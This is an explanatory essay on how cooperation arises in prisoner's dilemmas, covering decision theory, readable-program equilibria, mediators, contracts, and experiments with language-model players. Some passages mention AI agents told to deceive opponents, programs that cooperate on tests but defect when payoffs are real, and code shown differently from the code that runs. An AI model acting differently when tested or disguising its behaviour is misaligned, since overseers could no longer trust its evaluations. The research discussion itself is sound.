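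The case for cooperating with an exact copy seems strong to anyone who judges a way of deciding by its results, but causal decision theorists reject that standard. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory as unresolved since Robert Nozick raised it in 1969.

Functional decision theory has another difficulty, which is that Rose can compare her options only by imagining a mathematical procedure giving an output it doesn't give. Nobody has a satisfactory account of what else would then be true. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) concludes that the theory would need something like a formal theory of logical causality.

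The philosopher Will MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there may be no fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. Whether it does the same arithmetic depends on what the minus sign means in that country. This problem matters little for two identical machines, but it makes functional decision theory hard to apply to players who are only similar.

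Schwarz prefers to get cooperation by changing what agents want, since a causal reasoner who cares enough about the other player will cooperate. But that reasoner would cooperate even with a player who always defects, whereas a functional reasoner who cared only about her own payoff would not.

### Players who are merely rational

In *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, Isaac King argues that cooperating with another player makes sense if both decide in the same way, even if they differ in other respects. An exact copy of you with different hair, for example, would still be worth cooperating with. King thinks the usual assumption that both players are rational guarantees that they decide in the same way.

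One commenter replied that rational agents can have different goals and decide in very different ways. Another point in the discussion was that mutual defection is just as symmetric as mutual cooperation, so symmetry alone cannot rule it out. Similar skill doesn't guarantee similar choices in practice either. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 AI models and found that they performed similarly in games of coordination and strategic depth. But in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's models cooperated 69% to 72% of the time and Google's 8% to 57%.

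A commenter who teaches game theory proposed a variant in which, after both players have chosen, a random draw picks one of them and the other's move is changed to match. Cooperating is clearly right in this game, since each player's choice has an even chance of determining both moves. He objected that King's definition of rationality makes this game equivalent to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, although the two pose very different strategic problems.

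King answered such objections by saying that each player knows everything about the game, including how the other decides. But game theorists usually assume only that players know the rules and each other's payoffs. Chess players have complete information in this sense without knowing each other's plans.

Players who share a decision theory may still defect if they can't recognise each other. Suppose a fraction q of the population reasons exactly as Rose does, and everyone else chooses independently of her. The probability that her partner cooperates is then higher by q if she cooperates than if she defects, so cooperating is worthwhile only if q is above one half. If q is 40% and nobody can tell who is who, Rose and everyone who reasons like her will defect. When two of them meet, they get 1 each, although they would have cooperated and got 2 each if they had recognised each other.

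Announcing one's decision theory doesn't solve this, because an impostor who convinces Rose that he reasons as she does gets 3 instead of 1. A commenter on King's essay warned that people who have just learned about these theories may start cooperating with anyone who claims to share them. Their choices then no longer depend on how the other player actually decides, and a true functional reasoner would exploit them.

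Rose therefore needs good evidence of how Bill thinks, and greater intelligence helps only if it lets her get that evidence. Programs can sometimes get it by reading each other's code, as in Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014). Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that AI agents, unlike people, may well face copies or near-copies of themselves, for instance when different users use the same software. But being copies isn't enough for cooperation if the agents reason causally, and some common learning methods produce behaviour closer to causal than to evidential decision theory.

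### Perceived similarity

People may respond to similarity without having a view on decision theory. The psychologist Ilan Fischer proposed that they cooperate in a single game when they feel similar enough to the other player, and that the threshold is the same as in the matching calculation. In an experiment with 215 students, he varied the payoffs and how similar the other player seemed.

| Similarity needed | Cooperation with a dissimilar player | Cooperation with a similar player |
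|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 33% | 59% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 34% |

Cooperation rose with similarity and fell when the threshold was higher, as the theory predicts. But people may also like those who resemble them, or expect more kindness from them. Either could raise cooperation even if no one treats their own choice as evidence of the other player's choice.

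## Cooperation through readable programs, mediators and contracts

Even a causal reasoner will cooperate in a single game if her commitment can change what the other player does. Suppose Rose and Bill each submit a program to play the standard game once, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. Rose's choice of program affects how Bill's program behaves, so she wants the program that earns the most against his. This makes it an ordinary game with programs as moves. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a Nash equilibrium of such a game a "program equilibrium".

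### Programs that recognise their copies

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984, and Howard did in 1988. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If Rose submits anything else, Bill's program defects and she gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

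This equilibrium is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that the program defects against a version of itself that differs only by a comment, a note in the code that doesn't affect what it does. Even one extra character is enough to cause defection, so two programmers who have the same idea but use different programming languages will each get a payoff of 1.

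### Programs that look for a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof has to follow from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about what programs do. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

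When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them, like Critch himself, got it wrong at first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report that about 95% of some 100 computer science students and faculty predicted defection. In fact the programs cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

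If the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then they also prove P.

Here P can be any statement. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which P is a contradiction, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

To apply the theorem, let A be the statement "Rose's program cooperates with Bill's" and B the statement "Bill's program cooperates with Rose's". Both programs are FairBots, but their code may differ.

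1. Bill's program cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so if A is provable, B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
2. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each of them separately.
3. Therefore, if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
4. The first three steps use only the two programs' code and elementary logic, so the axioms can prove step 3.
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B". Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates.

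The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Here, logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, both programs cooperate". Suppose L has a proof. That proof can be checked using the axioms, so the axioms also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L gives a proof that both programs cooperate, which the programs find, so they cooperate. This shows that if L is provable, both programs cooperate, which is the statement L. The argument is therefore a proof of L, and both programs do cooperate. Neither program has to work through an endless chain of predictions about predictions.

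The same reasoning can make defection self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. It seems more lenient than FairBot because it never defects against a cooperator, yet two copies of it defect against each other. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when it meets FairBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) answers this for one proof system. The more lenient program is FairBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout, and the same swap turns any proof into another valid proof of equal length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and the more lenient program cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

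FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, so it gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

### Proofs of limited length

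Barasz and colleagues proved these results for programs with unlimited time to search. Critch's version of FairBot searches only proofs of up to k characters. If k is too small, two such programs find no proof and defect, but he proved that they cooperate once k is large enough. The result also holds for programs with different limits and different code, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate.

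Searching every possible string for a proof would take far too long, because the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues reply that a program can start with likely proofs. If it tries the known proof first, it finishes in a fraction of a second. But FairBot still defects against a cooperative program if that program's code is too tangled for FairBot to prove anything about it.

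In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) thinks that proving things about arbitrary code written by an adversary is hopeless in practice. He cites a 2013 open tournament in which programs received each other's code, but the top three ignored it and moved at random.

### Programs that simulate each other

A program could instead simulate the other program to see what it does. But if both do this, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem in 2019 with a program that cooperates without simulating with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program's play against it and copies its move. Conitzer and Oesterheld use a probability of 1%.

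When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a 1% chance of being the last, so the chain is about a hundred levels long on average. The last simulated program cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on up to the real players, so both always cooperate.

To see that this is an equilibrium, suppose Rose submits some other program, which cooperates with Bill's with probability x. Bill's program then cooperates with probability 0.01 + 0.99x. In the standard game she starts from 1, gains 2 if Bill cooperates and loses 1 if she does, so her expected payoff is

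1 + 2(0.01 + 0.99x) − x = 1.02 + 0.98x.

This is highest when x is 1, where she gets 2, compared with 1.02 for a constant defector. The same calculation works for any probability of outright cooperation below one half.

The method is harder to extend to groups. With three players, each simulation usually has to run the other two players' programs, so it starts 1.98 new simulations on average, and the total tends to grow exponentially. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls this a "hydra of simulations".

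Program equilibria have a folk theorem like the one for repeated games, so they can sustain equally lopsided divisions of the gains. If each program defects against any program other than the agreed one, neither player can gain by switching programs. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

### When the code shown is not the code that runs

All of this depends on honest disclosure. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without the other noticing, the only pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the standard game, Rose would replace her cooperative program with a defecting one that looks the same to Bill's program, and gain 1.

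Disclosure need not be perfect to sustain cooperation. Suppose Bill's program always recognises an honest FairBot and detects a disguised defector with probability q. If Rose submits a disguised defector, she gets 1 if Bill's program detects it and 3 if not, which averages 3 − 2q. She gets 2 by submitting an honest FairBot, so honesty is better for her when q is above one half. In the standard game, reputation had to be known with the same probability to sustain cooperation. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that replicator dynamics produced.

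Testing a program is a weaker safeguard against defection than reading it. Rose can write a program that cooperates on every test and defects when the payoffs are real, so testing deters her only if her program cannot distinguish a test from the real game.

An institution's rules can serve as a readable commitment, just as a program's code can. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions whose internal rules make each cooperate once it knows the other will. After inspecting each other's rules and staff, they sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement has no penalties attached and comes true because of the institutions' own rules.

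### Mediators

Players who cannot read each other's code can instead let a third party, called a mediator, choose their moves. Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz studied mediators in 2009. Suppose a mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. Rose's payoffs come first.

| | Bill delegates | Bill cooperates himself | Bill defects himself |
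|---|---|---|---|
| **Rose delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Rose cooperates herself** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Rose defects herself** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Bill does, Rose earns at least as much by delegating as by defecting, and she earns 1 more if he delegates too. So she needs to trust only the mediator, not Bill. In a repeated game, by contrast, she loses 1 if she tries to cooperate with a constant defector.

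Like the grim trigger, a plan that requires everyone to delegate is fragile in large groups, because one player who stays out ends cooperation for all.

### Contracts

A contract changes the payoffs instead of the moves. Suppose Rose and Bill agree that whoever cooperates receives 1.5 from the other player.

| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
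| **Rose defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the other player does, and any payment above 1 would make cooperating the dominant strategy. The contract takes effect only if both sign. A player who signs loses nothing if the other refuses, and if both sign, each gets 2 instead of 1.

In the three-player public goods game, a contributor loses 0.5, so payments of just over 0.25 from each of the other two are enough to make contributing worthwhile. On the lake, overfishing gained one fisher 6 tons over two months, so an overfisher who had to give slightly more than 1.5 tons to each of the other four would end up worse off. These payments only transfer gains between players, whereas the punishments in Fehr and Gächter's experiments destroyed some of the players' earnings.

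Contracts can also divide the gains unequally. If only Rose can propose one, she can demand 0.9 from Bill in return for mutual cooperation. She then gets 2.9 and he gets 1.1, still more than the 1 he would get without a contract.

It matters that the contract binds both players together. Tewolde and colleagues cite Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie's 2005 result that binding promises of payment don't achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when each player makes them separately. To see one difficulty in the standard game, suppose Rose and Bill each promise the other 1.5 for cooperating. Rose would do better to promise only 1.01, because Bill would still cooperate and she would end up with 2.49. Bill has the same incentive, so both promises shrink towards 1, where neither player has a reason to prefer cooperating. A contract that needs both signatures prevents this, because neither player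 can reduce their payment alone.

An unconditional commitment by one side doesn't help either. If Rose binds herself to cooperate and Bill knows it, he defects and gets 3.

### One theorem for four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues call repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts "cooperation mechanisms", because each makes cooperation possible in equilibrium while leaving players free to act as they did before. Their theorem covers all four. Take any game played once, one of its Nash equilibria, and an outcome that every player prefers to that equilibrium. Then:

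- with mediation or contracts, the players can reach the better payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium;
- with repetition or reputation, they can do so if the continuation probability is high enough.

The better outcome, such as mutual cooperation in the standard game, doesn't need to be an equilibrium of the original game.

In all the proofs, as with the grim trigger, players return to the old equilibrium if anyone departs from the plan. With mediation, the plan is to propose a mediator like the one above, vote only for it and delegate to it. If the players end up with a different mediator, they ignore it and defect. For reputation, players must also know whom their partner has met before, and whom those people had met, to tell whether a refusal was justified. If they know only the partner's own record, the proof gives a Nash equilibrium, but its threats may not be credible.

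The theorem doesn't exclude bad equilibria. Everyone defecting and rejecting any contract is still subgame perfect under all four mechanisms. If Bill is going to refuse every contract, Rose gains nothing by signing one. But a failed attempt to cooperate hurts Rose more under some mechanisms than others. If she signs a contract that Bill rejects, or delegates when he doesn't, she does no worse than if she had defected. Rational players should therefore find it easier to escape mutual defection through contracts or delegation than through repetition, if those devices are available.

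| Device | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Readable programs | Players show the code that actually runs, and the other side can analyse it | A player shows one program and runs another |
| Mediator | A third party that both trust to follow its announced plan, and moves that players can hand over | The mediator favours one side |
| Contract | Someone who can observe the moves and enforce payment, and payoffs that players can transfer | A player hides a defection or refuses to pay |

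The last requirement rules out contracts in some cases. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an object its owner is emotionally attached to, which would be worth less to anyone who received it as payment.

### Can language models read and write such commitments?

Language models can analyse code without proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84% of the time when they had replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models were less accurate on strategies that used randomness.

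This accuracy might be enough for the standard game. If a model correctly identified both cooperators and defectors 88% of the time, a cooperative program would receive cooperation 76 percentage points more often than a defecting one. This would raise its owner's expected payoff by 1.52, more than the 1 lost by cooperating. But nobody wrote these 239 programs to fool a reader, and a player in a real program game would have good reason to try.

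Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs that could read each other. Over ten stages, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which then played ten rounds. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents, and the honest ones were only moderately exploited. In simulated selection, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex coin-collecting game, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over.

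The programs mostly read each other's code at the first stage. Later, in the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat that responded to past moves. The experiment therefore shows that models can write cooperative strategies and adapt them to an opponent's code, but it provides less evidence on whether they would reach a program equilibrium in a single game, where there are no past moves to respond to.

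Glass replaced code with short documents in plain English. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what each strategy would do. One player at a time decides whether to split a sum equally or keep all of it. Of nine strategies, "share if and only if the other would share with me" scored highest and "always take" scored lowest. A strategy that always shared came second to last. The winning rule is circular in the same way as FairBot, since two players who follow it could consistently both share or both take. The model decided that they would share, without anything like Löb's theorem to justify it.

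The payoffs favoured cooperation, because players gained about five times as much from being shared with as they lost by sharing, compared with twice as much in the standard game. A model can also misread a strategy, so players gain from describing their strategies clearly.

Models can also design mediators and contracts. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, each model proposed one, and all players then voted. For the standard game and a game of trust, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. Cooperation was at least as good as defection, whatever the others did, under 81% of the contracts proposed for the standard game and 94% of those proposed for the public goods game. Weaker models, particularly GPT-4o, wrote more of the mediators that failed in the harder games. These failures mattered less because the players needed only one good proposal.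 In most combinations of game and mechanism, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

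## How today's AI models play against each other and against people

A language model's cooperation rate in a social dilemma doesn't by itself show whether the model is following its instructions, repeating a habit from its training, or acting on a correct understanding of which choices lead to the best outcome for it. Experimenters can learn more by changing the instructions, or by changing the game so that a player who understands it would play differently.

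Early models often cooperated more than people do. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) asked Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 to earn as many points as possible in 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents that moved at random. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 readily forgave opponents that defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time unless its opponent always cooperated. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten-round games. After an opponent defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again unless the experimenters had mentioned that players sometimes make mistakes.

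Some of this early cooperation came from misunderstanding the game. A random opponent doesn't react to what a player does, so constant defection would have earned the most in every game Fontana and colleagues ran. When Llama 2 could see the whole history of a game against a constant defector, it stopped cooperating after a few rounds but was cooperating fully again after round 50. When it could see only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. GPT-4 cooperated with a constant cooperator in all ten rounds, although defecting in the last round would have earned it 10 points instead of 8.

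### Reasoning models and free riding

Two studies in 2025 found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, tended to cooperate less than other models. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models in games played once. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player had 100 points and could keep them or give them to the other player, who would receive double. The payoffs are those of the standard game multiplied by 100. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials.

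| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95% | o1: 16% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 96% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 3% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 3% | R1: 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100% | The same model with extended thinking: 96% |

Reasoning did not destroy cooperation in two of the four pairs. DeepSeek-V3 nearly always defected without reasoning, so there was little cooperation for reasoning to destroy, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always cooperated with reasoning on. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, because it uses one model with reasoning switched on or off, while the models in the other pairs may also differ in their training.

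Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps before playing a single public goods game. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% when it wrote fifteen steps. But the model composed the steps itself, and in one five-step example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although the prompt had given it no goal. The drop may therefore reflect a selfish goal that GPT-4o introduced while planning, rather than a better understanding of the game.

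In repeated public goods games, o1 earned more than GPT-4o within mixed groups by free riding, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. Four copies of GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points over ten rounds, compared with 740 for four copies of o1. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o became less cooperative and o1 became somewhat more cooperative, and eventually fewer than half of their choices were cooperative.

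The other study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gave sets of seven identical agents a way to enforce contributions. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and joined either a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that didn't. Each group multiplied its members' contributions by 1.6 and shared the total equally among them. Every agent also received another 20 tokens, which members of the first group could spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent gave another member 1 token or took away 3.

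| Player | Average contribution | Share contributing 5 tokens or fewer | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

People in a similar experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The models without reasoning came closer to that average than the reasoning models did, but o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased. The results for high effort and for o1-preview come from single runs, so they are weak evidence.

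Contributing more did not raise o3-mini's earnings. At high effort, its agents earned less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Their contributions should have brought them about 47.5 tokens each, so punishment must have destroyed more than 10 tokens per agent in each round. The other models mostly preferred rewards, which only move tokens from one agent to another. People in the earlier experiment punished more often than they rewarded.

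Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also did not specify the agents' goal. Models that sustained cooperation cited the group's benefit in their written explanations far more often than models that drifted into defection. In one explanation, o1-mini treated the task as maximising its own payoff and concluded that it should contribute nothing. Such explanations may not reveal what produced a choice, but they suggest that the models differed in the goal they assumed as well as in how well they pursued it.

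### Six models under four cooperation mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues removed this ambiguity in the CoopEval experiments of 2026 by telling every model to maximise its own total points. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played the standard game, the three-player public goods game and two further dilemmas:

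- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. Two players who name $5 get $5 each, but one who names $4 against $5 gets $6. The same temptation then leads from $4 to $3 and from $3 to $2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the proceeds. If both cooperate, each gets 10. If only the first does, that player gets nothing and the other gets 20. If neither does, each gets 4.

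The models played each game once on its own and then with each of the four mechanisms from the previous section. Repeated games had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, and players could see the last three rounds. In the reputation games, partners changed every round. One version showed only the partner's record, while the other also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners. Every combination of models played three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in all.

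The table scales all results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, in which models with higher payoffs become more common.

| Mechanism | Average payoff, equal shares | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
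| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected, and selection removed the little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection increased cooperation. In the mediator case, for example, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator that the players had chosen. Both earned less than the rest, so they became rarer, and the remaining players then cooperated almost perfectly. Selection only changed the proportions of six existing models, so it could not produce a new model designed to exploit the others.

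Under contracts, some models initially gained more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, but this was usually no longer a problem once the models that occasionally defected had become rare.

Reputation produced much less cooperation than theory says it can. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. Overall, they cooperated even less when they could also see the records of their partners' earlier partners, which should have helped them recognise justified refusals to cooperate. Cooperation in the standard game also rose slightly when future rounds became less likely, although this weakens the incentive to protect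 a reputation.

In the repeated standard game, by contrast, cooperation hardly changed as δ rose from 0.7 to 0.9. The models may still have taken the future into account, because a player who expects reciprocity should cooperate throughout that range. A player needs to be only 43% confident that the other will reciprocate when δ is 0.7, and 11% confident when δ is 0.9. Testing a δ below 0.5, where cooperation can no longer be an equilibrium, would have shown more clearly whether the models considered the future.

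### What changed after 2025

The CoopEval results differ from those of 2025 because models without reasoning defected too. Gemini 3 Flash played both with and without reasoning. When there was no mechanism, its average payoff was 0.09 with reasoning and 0.13 without it. The corresponding payoffs were 0.63 and 0.65 with repetition, and 0.87 and 0.85 with mediators. This model defected in single games and earned much more in the others whether or not it wrote out its reasoning first.

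Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers may now train even their non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models. A simpler explanation for at least part of the change is the instructions the models received in the experiment. A model told to maximise its own points in a single standard game should defect, so its defection shows that it follows instructions and reads the payoffs correctly. It is little evidence of what the model would do if nobody had given it a selfish goal.

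Two experiments with GPT-4o give a rough idea of how much the prompt matters. The model cooperated 95% of the time in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, where the prompt stated no goal, and about half the time in the CoopEval version, which had the same payoffs but stated a goal. The CoopEval prompt also asked it to reason in steps, so the goal may not be the only cause of the difference. GPT-4o didn't always follow the goal well either, and in some cases it correctly identified the best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

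The other CoopEval models usually justified cooperation as benefiting themselves and hardly ever mentioned fairness or social norms. Apart from a few responses by Gemini with reasoning, they gave no arguments for cooperating in the single games. Their cooperation with mediators and contracts is therefore better evidence of strategic understanding than GPT-4o's 95% cooperation rate in a single game. But that understanding was uneven, as GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o regularly failed to choose the better equilibrium in a stag hunt, where players gain nothing by exploiting a cooperative partner.

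### Cooperation from habit and from trial and error

If a model cooperates because it has calculated that cooperation benefits it, it should cooperate less when it won't meet the same partner again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with earlier data on people over 100 rounds. People cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% when their partners kept changing. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated every time in both conditions, and Gemma 7B cooperated 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% with changing partners. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one.

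These models were prompted to maximise their points, so a selfish goal is not enough to produce selfish play if a model doesn't connect it to the situation. But the comparison is weak because it rests on very few games and the models were also prompted to act as people with a limited ability to calculate.

Simple learning algorithms have no such habits. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compared people with Q-learning, a method that starts with no information about which moves bring good payoffs and learns from the results. With a memory of one round, the algorithm stores eight numbers, one for each of the two moves after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. After every round, it adjusts the number for the move it just made, based on the payoff and the estimated future payoffs. It usually makes the move with the higher number but sometimes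 makes the other.

These algorithms responded to incentives much as people do. They cooperated more when the payoff from mutual cooperation was higher and when future payoffs mattered more, and they cooperated only in games that had a cooperative equilibrium. People still cooperated occasionally when the incentives were against it, and they cooperated more than the algorithms when trusting a partner was very risky.

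The algorithms and people sustained cooperation in different ways. Both used tit-for-tat, but the algorithms hardly ever used grim trigger and often used win-stay, lose-shift, which is rare among people. Some algorithms learned to cooperate only after both players defected. Two players using this strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which would give each an average payoff of 1.5 per round in the standard game.

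Kasberger and colleagues had ChatGPT play the same games. At medium levels of δ and the reward for cooperation, it cooperated about as often as people. Unlike that of people and the algorithms, its behavior barely changed when either level did. A test at a single medium setting would have made ChatGPT look like a good model of human cooperation, even though it barely responded to the incentives that largely determine what people do.

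### When a longer memory reduces cooperation

Repeated play sustains cooperation because players remember earlier rounds, but a longer record can also keep them aware of old defections. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each one. They told the models to focus on their long-term total payoff. They used the same four dilemmas as CoopEval and tested seven open models: Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and two sizes of GPT-OSS.

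In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the models saw more of the history. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma when it could see the last two rounds, but in 21% when it could see the last 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more at every history length. CoopEval would not have detected this effect, because its models never saw more than four rounds.

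Even when mistakes are rare, a long record is likely to contain at least one defection. If each of two cooperative players defects by accident in 1% of rounds, the last two rounds contain a defection 4% of the time, while the last 80 contain one 80% of the time. A player could ignore older defections, but many models apparently didn't. When Liu and colleagues replaced the visible history with invented cooperative records of the same length, cooperation recovered substantially, so the length of the text was not the main problem.

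Asking the models to reason before each move often made the decline worse, which seems consistent with the 2025 findings, but the content of the reasoning also mattered. Models that kept cooperating wrote more about long-term consequences and less about past moves and risks. Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games.

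This training may have taught the model to cooperate rather than to think ahead, since 98% of the examples ended in cooperation. But the improvement carried over to games with different names for the moves, so the model hadn't simply memorised an answer. A stricter test would check whether the trained model still defects when the game is about to end or its partner never cooperates.

### Partners' strategies, reputations and faces

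de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, varied what models knew about their partners. The models played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation paid 5 points, mutual defection 3, lone defection 7 and lone cooperation 2. Their partners were computer programs that followed either a generous strategy or an extortionate one. Before the game, each model learned that its partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation. After each round, it saw a picture of the partner's face, which could show joy at having cooperated, for example, or joy at having exploited the model.

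The older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, responded to the partner's behavior, reputation and face. The newer ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, relied mainly on behavior. They cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. Reputation had a smaller effect on them, with cooperation rates of 62% for partners with a good reputation and 42% for those with a bad one. Faces made no difference to the newer models overall, though they did affect Gemini 3.

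De Melo and colleagues used a second game, the "harmony game", to test whether the models understood the payoffs. In this game, a player gets a higher payoff by cooperating, whatever the other player does. The older models still cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they tried to match what they expected their partner to do. The newer models always cooperated. They also did better than the older ones when the researchers reduced their reasoning, so part of the improvement probably came from training.

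Better understanding doesn't guarantee the best reply to an extortioner. Cooperating usually earns the most against an extortioner whose strategy never changes, but the newer models mostly defected. They had no information that could show their partner was a fixed program.

The last round separates strategic cooperation from other kinds, because no later round can reward a player for cooperating. Against generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but if the reputation was bad, Gemini's choice depended partly on the partner's face. Claude gave up 2 points by cooperating, so its choice must have come from a habit, a concern for the partner or a rule about how to treat people who cooperate. A partner who knows this can safely defect against Claude in the last round.

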